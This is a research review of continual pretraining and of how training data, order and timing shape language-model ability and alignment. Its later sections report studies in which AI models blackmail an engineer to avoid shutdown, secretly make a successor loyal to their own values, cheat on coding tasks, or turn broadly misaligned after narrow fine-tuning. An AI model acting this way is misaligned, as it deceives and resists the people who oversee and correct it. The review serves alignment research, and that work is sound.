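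Adding replay without reducing the amount of new data takes more compute. If half of each batch is old data, training on the same amount of new text takes twice as much compute. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues compared this with using the compute for a larger model in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025). They trained models with up to 6 billion weights on 100 billion tokens in each of several languages, one language at a time. A replay share of 25% was a better use of compute than a larger model, but going up to 50% was not.

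Thede and colleagues also propose a way to avoid choosing a share in advance. At each step, their program scores twice as many passages as it needs and trains on the best half:

score = current loss − reference loss

Each passage's score is its current loss minus its loss under a reference model. For old text, the reference is the original model, so the score measures how much the model has forgotten. For new text, the reference is a version trained only on the new text, so the score measures how much is left to learn. Suppose the loss on an old passage has risen from 0.80 to 1.10, while a legal passage has a loss of 1.20 now and 1.05 under the specialized version. The old passage scores 0.30 and the legal one 0.15, so the old one has priority. Replay of old text starts at almost nothing and rises to between 19% and 32% of the batch near the end. On legal text, the model learned as much as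 with a fixed 10% share of replay and forgot less (0.071, and 4.9 points of accuracy). The scoring takes extra computing, and the specialized version has to be trained first.

Engineers can avoid the need for old data by training without replay, then averaging the resulting weights with those of the original model. When the trained version counted for 80% of the average, the legal model had a loss of 0.970 and its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, about the same as with 10% replay. Thede and colleagues rank averaging below replay because forgetting measured by loss was three times as high with averaging (0.390), but the two methods are about equal on their benchmark scores.

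### Replay without the original data

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so anyone else who adapts their models needs a substitute. Thede and colleagues used NVIDIA's data for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. When they trained the model on German, making NVIDIA's data 32% of the training mix reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.8 points to 3.9.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, let the model write its own replay data. They gave the assistant version of Llama 3.2 1B nothing but the marker that begins a text, and it produced passages like those in a pretraining corpus, such as the opening of a medical article. They then trained the model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, with the objective

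total loss = loss on new text + λ × divergence from the original model on replay text

where λ sets the strength of the second term. This almost eliminated the decline on three knowledge tests. It worked equally well with text from the Olmo 3 corpus, because the second term only asks the model to keep its old predictions, whatever the text. When Marek and colleagues used ordinary next-token training on the Olmo text instead, the model forgot more than with no replay at all, perhaps because it now had a second unfamiliar body of text to learn. That conflicts with the Qwen result, which also came from next-token training on another developer's data, so the safer choice is to use the original model's predictions as the target. The three tests don't cover refusals or conversation.

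Replay can also help a model learn the new material. In Kotha and Liang's experiments, mixing in general text improved results as much as having up to 1.87 times as much new text, even though the new text made up a smaller part of the final stage. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque, replay raised its accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. Replay helped most when the model had seen little of the new kind of text before.

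All of these experiments use replay to prevent forgetting. Adding old data after forgetting has occurred may be less effective, since it did not restore lost abilities in the pilot runs for the Qwen3.8 byte conversion.

### Overtraining

Longer pretraining can improve a base model yet make it a worse starting point for a repair. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining and trained each on the same example conversations, choosing the best learning rate for each version. The base model improved all the way to 3 trillion tokens. After the extra training, however, the version from 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the version from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. It was roughly level with the version from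 1.5 trillion. They saw no such decline in OLMo models with 7 billion weights, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

They attribute the decline to growing sensitivity. In models with 15 to 90 million weights, they added random noise to the finished weights, and the same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. At first the benefit of more pretraining outweighs this, and later it doesn't. They prove a version of the result for a simple two-layer linear network with *d* inputs, which learns the features of its data one by one, strongest first. If the noise has variance γ², learning one more feature of strength σ changes the loss after the noise by at least

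(2*d*γ² − σ) × σ

The term σ² is the feature's contribution to the prediction, and 2*d*γ²σ is the damage noise does through the new connections. If 2*d*γ² is 0.5, a feature of strength 0.3 makes the disturbed network worse by at least 0.06, even though it improves the undisturbed one.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the sensitivity to the falling learning rate. The idea is easiest to see with one weight *x* and a loss of ½*sx*², where *s* is the sharpness, meaning how steeply the loss curves. A training step with learning rate η turns *x* into

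(1 − η*s*) × *x*

which shrinks towards the minimum only if *s* is below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle only where the sharpness is below 20, and at 0.01 the limit is 200. A low rate at the end of pretraining therefore lets the model settle in a narrow valley, where a later update of ordinary size does more harm.

The best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. Rofin and colleagues found that both the estimated sharpness and the forgetting after further training jumped when the rate began to fall. If the number of tokens were the cause, forgetting should have grown throughout pretraining. In Apertus 8B, which had a similar schedule, the sharpness also stayed flat until the rate began to fall. They note that this is a correlation and that most of their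 models have between 1 and 3 billion weights. Results from Springer and colleagues also complicate the explanation, because their small models all finished with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained longer were more sensitive. The two findings may still be compatible, because a longer run spends more steps at low rates.

Limited capacity is another possible cause. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 tokens per weight. Even with the penalty for changed predictions, it could not learn Spanish without losing English, while a model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight could. OLMo-1B, at about 3,000 tokens per weight, falls between the two. But capacity can't be the only cause. Rofin and colleagues trained four models, each with 1 billion weights, at different learning rates until they reached the same loss on the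 new examples. The models trained at lower rates forgot less, even though all four had the same capacity.

A low learning rate is thus the simplest protection for a heavily trained model, but it slows learning. When Marek and colleagues trained small models, dividing the rate by ten eventually meant ten times as many steps to learn the same material. With replay, they could keep the rate high and still avoid most of the forgetting.

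### Plasticity loss

Besides forgetting old material, a model can become slower at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge of Zyphra tested for this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026). They trained eight models, with 5 to 314 million weights outside the embeddings, on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn. They used 5 billion tokens for each language, then repeated the cycle with fresh samples, up to 48 times.

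After each cycle, they made a copy of the model, trained it on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded its loss along the way and then discarded it. The main model therefore never learned any Vietnamese. The measure is the area under the loss curve (AUC), which is smaller when the copy learns faster:

change after cycle *k* = 100 × (AUCₖ ÷ AUC₁ − 1)

If the loss during the Vietnamese training averages 3.00 after the first cycle and 2.97 after the fifth, the change is −1%. The optimizer started fresh for each language, so any slowdown must have come from the weights.

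At first, practice with other languages helps with Vietnamese, and the area shrinks. Later it grows again in every model. The two smallest models got worse from the first cycle on, while the one with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. The effects are small: the largest model's best result was a little over 1.5% better than its first. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues define the onset as the point where the curve is lowest, and fitted

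*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269

where *P* is the number of weights outside the embeddings and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before onset. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't switch abruptly from one language to another, so the three smallest models, with up to 27 million weights, were also trained on all eight languages mixed together. They lost plasticity too, but the largest of the three lost it more slowly, falling back to its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one after another.

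The cause of the decline is unknown. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units in one layer became almost inactive, but the 12-million-weight model kept getting worse without any such increase in inactive units. The average size of the weights and the behaviour of the attention heads also did not consistently track the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test possible remedies such as stronger weight decay and resetting inactive units.

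### Extrapolating to large models

The table applies the formula to larger models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues give the figures for 1 and 7 billion weights, and the rest come from the same calculation.

| Weights outside the embeddings | Predicted onset (tokens) | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 314 million | 0.7 trillion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
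| 1 trillion | 540 trillion | 540 |

They point out that the second and third rows agree with Springer and colleagues, who found a decline after about 2.5 trillion tokens in a 1-billion-weight model and none up to 3 trillion in larger ones. This support is weaker than it looks because Springer and colleagues measured scores after further training, which are also affected by forgetting, while the Vietnamese test measures only how fast a model learns. The learning rate in the Zyphra runs also stayed constant after each warm-up, so the learning-rate decay that Rofin and colleagues blame can't have caused the slowdown in those runs. The two studies may have found different effects that happen to start at similar points in training.

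A model with a trillion weights is about 3,200 times larger than the largest one in the study. The formula is based on eight model sizes, two of which fit it poorly, and on one test language, and it doesn't cover mixtures of experts. Still, the exponent would have to be very wrong for plasticity loss to be an immediate problem at that size. Even with an exponent of 0.7, plasticity loss would begin at about 200 trillion tokens, far more than the 35 trillion that Liquid AI used for the model whose vocabulary it later doubled.

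Small models trained for very long are more likely to be affected. Liquid AI's model has only 8 billion weights, so its predicted onset by the formula is roughly 10 trillion tokens. It still recovered fully from the change of vocabulary, so a model past its predicted onset can evidently be repaired, though this one may have needed more training than a less heavily trained model would have.

### Domain data from the start or at the end

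Even a model that has lost no plasticity may learn less from late data than it would have learned from the same data earlier. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from DatologyAI, a company that selects training data for developers, tests this with about 300 million tokens each of music notation, chemistry and mathematical proofs. The researchers pretrained models with 1 billion weights on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, up to 5% of those tokens came from the subject being tested, with its text repeated as many as 33 times. The other runs used only general text. The researchers then trained every model on that subject alone until the model's loss on unseen text stopped falling, so the models without early exposure got as many passes over the text as helped them.

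| Subject | Reduction in final loss from early exposure | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a model three times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

Late training could not match these reductions in loss, though they look small. The last column compares the early-exposure model with a larger one, of 3 billion weights, that was trained on the subject only at the end. In mathematics, the early-exposure model did better. Early exposure also raised accuracy by up to 6 points on a multiple-choice version of a mathematics test and reduced forgetting of general knowledge.

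DatologyAI's explanation is overfitting. A model that trains only on a small set of texts memorizes them, and its loss on unseen text begins to rise after about five passes. When the same texts are spread thinly through general data, the model can train on them dozens of times and still generalize. Replay also mixes general data into the final stage, but with 10% or 20% replay the late-exposure models remained behind in music notation, the only subject tested this way.

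Adding specialized text early in training can be worse than adding it late. A long pretraining run repeated 30 million tokens of music notation so often that the model overfitted. Adding the text only in the last 20 billion tokens, at a 1% share, worked better. With 3 million tokens, even this schedule repeated the text too often. But Kotha and Liang found that moving some of their 4 million tokens to the earlier stage helped for mathematics and instructions, though not for code. Their runs lasted only 4 billion tokens in total, so each text was repeated far less often.

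These results seem to contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, whose models learned German late and matched models that had seen it from the start. The amount of new text probably explains the difference. With hundreds of billions of tokens, a model can keep learning without repeating anything, so the order matters little. With a few hundred million, the model overfits before it catches up, and more compute doesn't help. A developer with a finished model and little data can collect or generate more text, or start from a larger model. Both remedies apply to knowledge and skills, but late data about how an AI assistant should behave may work differently.

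## Behaviour learned from pretraining data, and when it can be changed

When a text begins "You are an AI assistant", a base model continues it the way its training data suggests an AI would behave. That data includes novels about murderous computers, news about chatbots that lied and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the resulting mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour (misaligned behaviour works against what developers and users intend). They tested whether text about AI shapes this prior and whether developers can still change it after pretraining.

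### Four versions of one model

The experiment compares four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differ only in the text about AI in their training data. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Training cost about $35,000 per model.

The unfiltered model got ordinary web text. For the filtered model, a blocklist removed documents that named AI companies or fictional machines such as HAL 9000, or that mentioned a robot or AI together with a word such as "kills". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including plenty of harmless text, and the researchers replaced it by repeating other documents. The last two models got unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the harmful option in one set of documents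 and behaves well in the other, often after considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Tice and colleagues generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these questions, with about 2,800 documents of each type per question. They generated none for the other 1,503, which come from a textbook on AI safety. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

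| Text about AI in training | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added misaligned documents | 51% | 40% |
| Added aligned documents | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the first and third models had little preference on the questions with matching documents. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Each question appeared with its options in both orders, so this tendency pulls the score towards 50%. It may account for part of the gap between 45% and 31%, so the evidence that ordinary web text makes models misaligned is weaker than the gap suggests.

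Guessing can't explain the 9%, because a model has to recognize the aligned option to choose it that consistently. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model's training data contained very few examples of an AI in such a situation, so the model had little basis for choosing.

All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Ordinary post-training did not remove the difference between the unfiltered model and the one trained with aligned documents. When the researchers added the prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

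### Adding the documents at the end

Tice and colleagues tested whether the documents had to come early by continuing to pretrain the finished unfiltered base model on 1 billion tokens, half from aligned documents and half replayed from midtraining. They also tried adding the documents only during midtraining, and repeated both experiments with misaligned documents. The table shows the misalignment rates on the questions with matching documents. The rates after post-training were measured without a system prompt.

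| When the documents were added | Aligned, base model | Aligned, after post-training | Misaligned, base model | Misaligned, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| After midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Continued pretraining on the aligned documents ended at 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for adding them throughout training. It achieved 91% of that method's improvement with one eleventh as much synthetic text, and lengthened the model's training by 0.2%. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, the results were nearly equal, at 9.4% and 9.3%. On the textbook questions, without a prompt, they were 12.6% and 9.6%.

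This is good evidence that pretraining doesn't permanently fix a model's behaviour. The model had already processed 550 billion tokens with the usual mix of stories about AI, yet a short extra stage changed its choices almost as much as training it differently from the beginning. Late data worked less well in DatologyAI's experiments with chemistry and music notation, where the model had to learn a new subject. In this case the model probably had less to learn, because a model trained on web text has already learned what deception is. The documents mainly have to change which action it predicts an AI will take.

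The repair lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 47%. MMLU fell from 53% to 47%, a loss of about a fifth of the model's margin over guessing. Adding the documents throughout lowered the average further, to 45%.

The late change was also less stable. During post-training, the misalignment rate rose from 0.9% to 15.2% in the model given the documents late, but only from 9.2% to 13.2% in the model given them throughout. The midtraining-only model ended at 24.2% with the same documents, and nobody has explained why. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, and their error estimates cover only variation in question wording, so how the late versions rank is uncertain.

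After post-training, the researchers trained the assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and their misalignment rates stayed close to earlier levels. In this test, they found no sign of elasticity, the tendency of a model to return to what it learned in pretraining.

If late training can easily improve a prior, it can also easily damage it. An assistant trained on half a billion tokens of misaligned documents just before post-training showed 45.7% misalignment, compared with 34.9% for a model not trained on them.

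### Limits of the experiment

Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task with real tools. The synthetic documents also came from the test questions. The textbook questions partly address this overlap, but they cover similar risks in the same format.

Post-training was also a weak point of comparison. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test covers deception, sabotage and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues also ran the test on the ordinary Olmo 3 7B assistant, which is similar in size but had much more training. It scored 15.2% without a prompt, the same as their late repair, so better general training can apparently achieve a similar result. Their own models had no reinforcement learning, which makes up a growing share of training at the leading companies.

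The aligned documents did not protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts to behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues trained all four assistants on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every version became broadly misaligned. After training on the financial advice, the assistant that had also been trained on aligned documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

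This damage is easy to reverse, at least as far as tests can measure. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned models with 7 to 14 billion weights by training them on bad answers from one topic and type of task, such as medical tutoring. Training them afterwards on good answers from almost any topic and task brought misalignment close to zero, even when the good answers had nothing in common with the bad ones. Pretraining data may still affect how far the damage spreads. In a small model trained on artificial data, a larger share of misaligned examples in pretraining made later misalignment spread more widely from a hard task.

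*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned assistants with their base models question by question. The harmlessness scores correlated at only about 0.3, so the pretrained model explains a small part of the pattern and the bad examples must contribute much of the rest.

### Why some bad data can help

Surprisingly, the table on timing shows that the model that read misaligned documents throughout training ended at 26.9% after post-training, lower than the 34.9% for the model that read none. Tice and colleagues suspect that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, an idea from *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

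A network represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal vectors. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. For a concept *i* with direction *v*ᵢ, a vector of length 1, Li and colleagues define

entanglement(*i*) = the largest value of | *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ | over all other concepts *j*

Suppose an engineer pushes the model's internal vector 2 units away from toxicity. If the toxicity direction has an entanglement of 0.8 with a harmless concept, the push also moves the vector 1.6 units along that concept's direction, which harms the model's other abilities. If the entanglement is 0.2, the push moves it only 0.4 units along that direction.

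Li and colleagues first trained tiny networks with four dimensions on 12 artificial patterns. Even the best possible arrangement leaves some overlap. With *N* patterns in *M* dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

√{ (*N* − *M*) ÷ [ (*N* − 1) × *M* ] }

which is 0.43 here. Patterns that were rare in the data had more entangled directions than the others, and the difference shrank as the researchers added examples. If toxicity works the same way, a developer who removes nearly all toxic text leaves the model with a poorly separated idea of it.

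They then trained versions of OLMo-1B, each on the same 20 billion or so tokens of clean web text, and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. More 4chan text made the base model more toxic, but also better at recognizing toxicity. Linear classifiers applied to the model's attention heads were on average about one percentage point more accurate at 25% than at 0%, and more of them reached high accuracy.

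Those accurate heads made the model easier to correct. The researchers shifted the output of 30 heads away from toxicity while the model was writing. As the share of 4chan text in the training data rose, the steered model's output became less toxic up to a point, then more toxic. Up to that point, it was less toxic than the output of an equally steered model trained only on clean text. Steering also preserved general ability better than the fine-tuning methods they compared it with.

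The result comes from one small model and concerns abusive language, which is easy to recognize. It also depends on steering, and anyone who runs the base model without it gets the more toxic version. The argument covers behaviour that the model should understand and avoid, so it doesn't apply to filtering out hazardous knowledge, which is meant to keep the model from ever learning the material.

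### When to start safety data

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argue that unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them, so developers should deal with them during pretraining. To let the model learn from harmful web text without learning to imitate it, they rated text for harm from 0 to 5, then had a language model rewrite harmful passages with an explanation of the harm. A page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst passages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, or articles that draw a moral lesson.

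They also placed a special marker at random points in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the marker when a passage was unsafe. While the model writes, a program called SafeBeam keeps several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the ones most likely to be followed by the marker. Together, these measures reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 38.8% to 8.4% in a model with 1.7 billion weights, though the model refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

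Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same materials to study timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained four models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. For three of them, they introduced the rewritten passages, refusals and markers after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training, and used only safe text before that point. They trained the fourth only on safe text. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

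| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Attack strings optimized against each model | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The best time to introduce the safety material depends on how the developer will run the model. SafeBeam needs accurate predictions of the marker, and a model trained with the marker from the beginning gets the most practice at predicting it. Consistent with this, a linear classifier separated safe from harmful text best in the models that started earliest. For ordinary sampling, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model which first learns language and general facts can connect the safety material to what it has already learned, while an earlier start may teach it only superficial rules. They did not test this explanation.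 SafeBeam's results under optimized attacks also don't fit the pattern.

Starting later also reduces the amount of safety data. A model that starts the safety mixture at 0% of training sees it for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% sees it for only 240 billion. Since more safety data wasn't consistently better, the amount alone can't explain the results. Under ordinary sampling, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe of the four, which supports Li and colleagues.

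Even when the material was introduced at the latest point tested, far more training remained than any repair of a finished model would use, so the study provides little evidence about whether developers can add this material afterwards. The markers may be the hardest part to add. Maini and colleagues found that when a model learned them only during fine-tuning, a further round of harmless fine-tuning broke the association.

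### Larger models with reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of aligned documents and another on the same amount of misaligned documents. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had example-based training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training.

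On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the first study. In chat tests, the two kinds of documents mostly had the same effect, and both copies scored at least as well as the one without documents. The aligned copy did better on a blackmail scenario, and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that check whether it cheats, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

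If misaligned documents help about as much as aligned ones, the model probably isn't copying the characters in them. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make the subject of alignment more prominent, so the model learns good behaviour faster from reinforcement learning. The documents may also help the model notice when it is being tested, which would raise its scores without making it safer.

Anthropic got better results with different documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training was ordinary chats without tools. The researchers concluded that in situations this training didn't cover, the models fell back on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI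 in the story had a name other than Claude.

Training a base model on stories about AIs acting admirably and on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but it also made other changes to safety training, so the better behaviour of those models doesn't show how much the documents contribute.

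Post-training can also close such gaps. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, and misbehaviour in three similar tests fell from 22% to about 1%. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was still 19%.

Anthropic's stories worked, but in a smaller test, Tice and colleagues found that fiction about friendly AI companions was much less effective than documents about the risks covered by their test questions. Claude is a far more capable model than the one they tested, and Anthropic's stories describe the character's reasons as well as its actions, but nobody has tested which difference matters. Anthropic's results may also differ from OpenAI's because Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's deliberately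 left safety out.

### How later training overrides the documents

Documents seem to have the most influence when the later examples can be interpreted in more than one way. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different specifications, then gave them identical alignment training, and the models generalized to different values.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how robust this is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using models with up to 110 billion weights. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents describes AIs that follow a charter of fair rules, and another describes AIs that choose the cheapest crew. They trained each model on 190 million tokens from one set, then on 8,192 examples in which both policies pick the same crew. They then tested the models on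 cases where the policies pick different crews. The largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on the other set.

The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the opposite policy. These few clear examples outweighed a very large number of descriptions. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in one model, and choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46% in the other.

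The documents were also a weak substitute for missing examples. When the later training demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. A model with 27 billion weights improved only from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the documents described the two rules but no longer demonstrated them. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the final training stage used examples, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

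In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found that even unrelated training can remove the effect. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on questions and answers. This advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals. The original comparison was uneven because the documents contained 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers, but the loss of the advantage is still informative.

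These experiments used far less text than pretraining does, and Baines and colleagues note that leading companies may have better methods. A developer who repairs a model this way has to keep any later training stage consistent with the documents, and conflicts can be hard to notice. In conversation, the charter models trained with and without the 2% of conflicting examples described the charter equally well and endorsed it about equally often, even though the model trained with them had almost stopped following it.

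## Whether later training replaces earlier learning or covers it

When post-training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, the old tendency to comply may disappear, or it may stay in the weights while the model usually refuses. The two cases look the same in ordinary tests, but a tendency that remains could return during later training, even if nobody intends it.

Zettlemoyer's view that later stages mostly expose what a model learned in pretraining is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. In their version, alignment only teaches the model which formats to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticizes this claim's vague terms. Some supporters point to how few examples alignment needs, and others to how few weights it has to change. Critics reply that on many tasks, performance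 levels off only after a lot of post-training.

### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a mechanism they call elasticity and drew two predictions from it. A pretrained model should be harder to move away from its original behaviour than to move back (resistance). The further alignment has moved the model, the faster it should return when later training pushes the other way (rebound).

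The argument treats training as compression. A model that gives a text probability *p* can encode it in −log₂ *p* bits, so a lower training loss means a shorter code. A model of limited size has to encode a huge pretraining dataset D₁ and a small alignment dataset D₂, and it saves more bits overall by fitting the huge one well. Ji and colleagues then add a little new data and derive, up to a constant,

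|D₁| × Δ₁ = |D₂| × Δ₂

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in the mismatch (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model and that dataset. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, in which the stiffer spring stretches less. Suppose pretraining used 1 trillion tokens and alignment used 1 billion. If the new data change the mismatch with the pretraining data by 0.0002, they change the mismatch with the alignment data by 0.2, a thousand times as much.

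The proof assumes that all tokens are 0 or 1, that the model fits the first part of every response perfectly, and that larger models fit a longer part. It also assumes that the datasets are unrelated and that the probabilities of their responses follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution. The least realistic assumption is that the model fits all the data together, as if they were shuffled, whereas real training puts the alignment data last. Under these assumptions, a billion alignment tokens would hardly change a model trained on a trillion others, but real assistants behave very differently from their base models.

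There is also a problem with the direction of the change. Ji and colleagues conclude that the new data worsen the fit to both datasets. But a model that fits D₁ and D₂ together as well as possible has already minimized |D₁| × loss₁ + |D₂| × loss₂. At a minimum, a small step in any direction leaves this sum unchanged to first order, so

|D₁| × Δloss₁ = −|D₂| × Δloss₂

The factor of a thousand still holds, but one loss must fall when the other rises, and which one falls depends on the new data. The published proof does not show this because it omits a term as large as the result. The mathematics can therefore explain why alignment might be fragile, but not why a model should drift back towards pretraining in particular, which is a claim that depends on the experiments.

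### Tests of resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on general instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, saving a copy after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on responses written by later ones, and later copies on responses written by earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' responses gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from 30% to almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721). However, the earlier copies may write more predictable text, which would also lower the loss.

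To test for rebound, researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative examples. The models given more positive examples had better scores before the negative training, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. All the scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off.

Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the first drop was steeper in the larger models. It was also steeper in TinyLlama versions with more pretraining, up to 3 trillion tokens. On film reviews, the effect also appeared in a model with 72 billion weights, with a different training method (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and when the negative examples came first.

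These results show that a small amount of data can undo much of a model's alignment, but they only partly fit the spring analogy. A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain why the models with the most positive training, which started highest, ended lowest. The negative examples also taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the drop combines new learning with any return to pretrained behaviour. And the TinyLlama result might arise because heavily trained models are more sensitive in general, which the overtraining experiments found without any alignment.

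Training on harmless data is a cleaner test because it doesn't teach the opposite behaviour. Tice and colleagues saw no return to pretraining levels after such training, but Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a partial return in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They ranked 15,000 harmless examples by gradient size, meaning how strongly each would change an aligned model's weights, and trained on 3,000 at a time. The table shows each resulting model's mismatch with the pretrained and aligned models, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

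| Model | Examples used | Mismatch with pretrained model | Mismatch with aligned model | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| | Medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| | Medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

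Before this training, 2.1% of harmful requests succeeded with Qwen and 3.2% with Llama. The examples with large gradients did the most damage and left both models closest to their pretrained versions, as elasticity predicts. But many of those examples were tasks with very short answers, such as classification, so the models may mainly have lost the assistant's wordy style. The direction of the gradients was weaker evidence, because it matched the direction back to the pretrained weights only slightly in the last layer and not at all in the middle layers.

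### Rebound without a pull from pretraining

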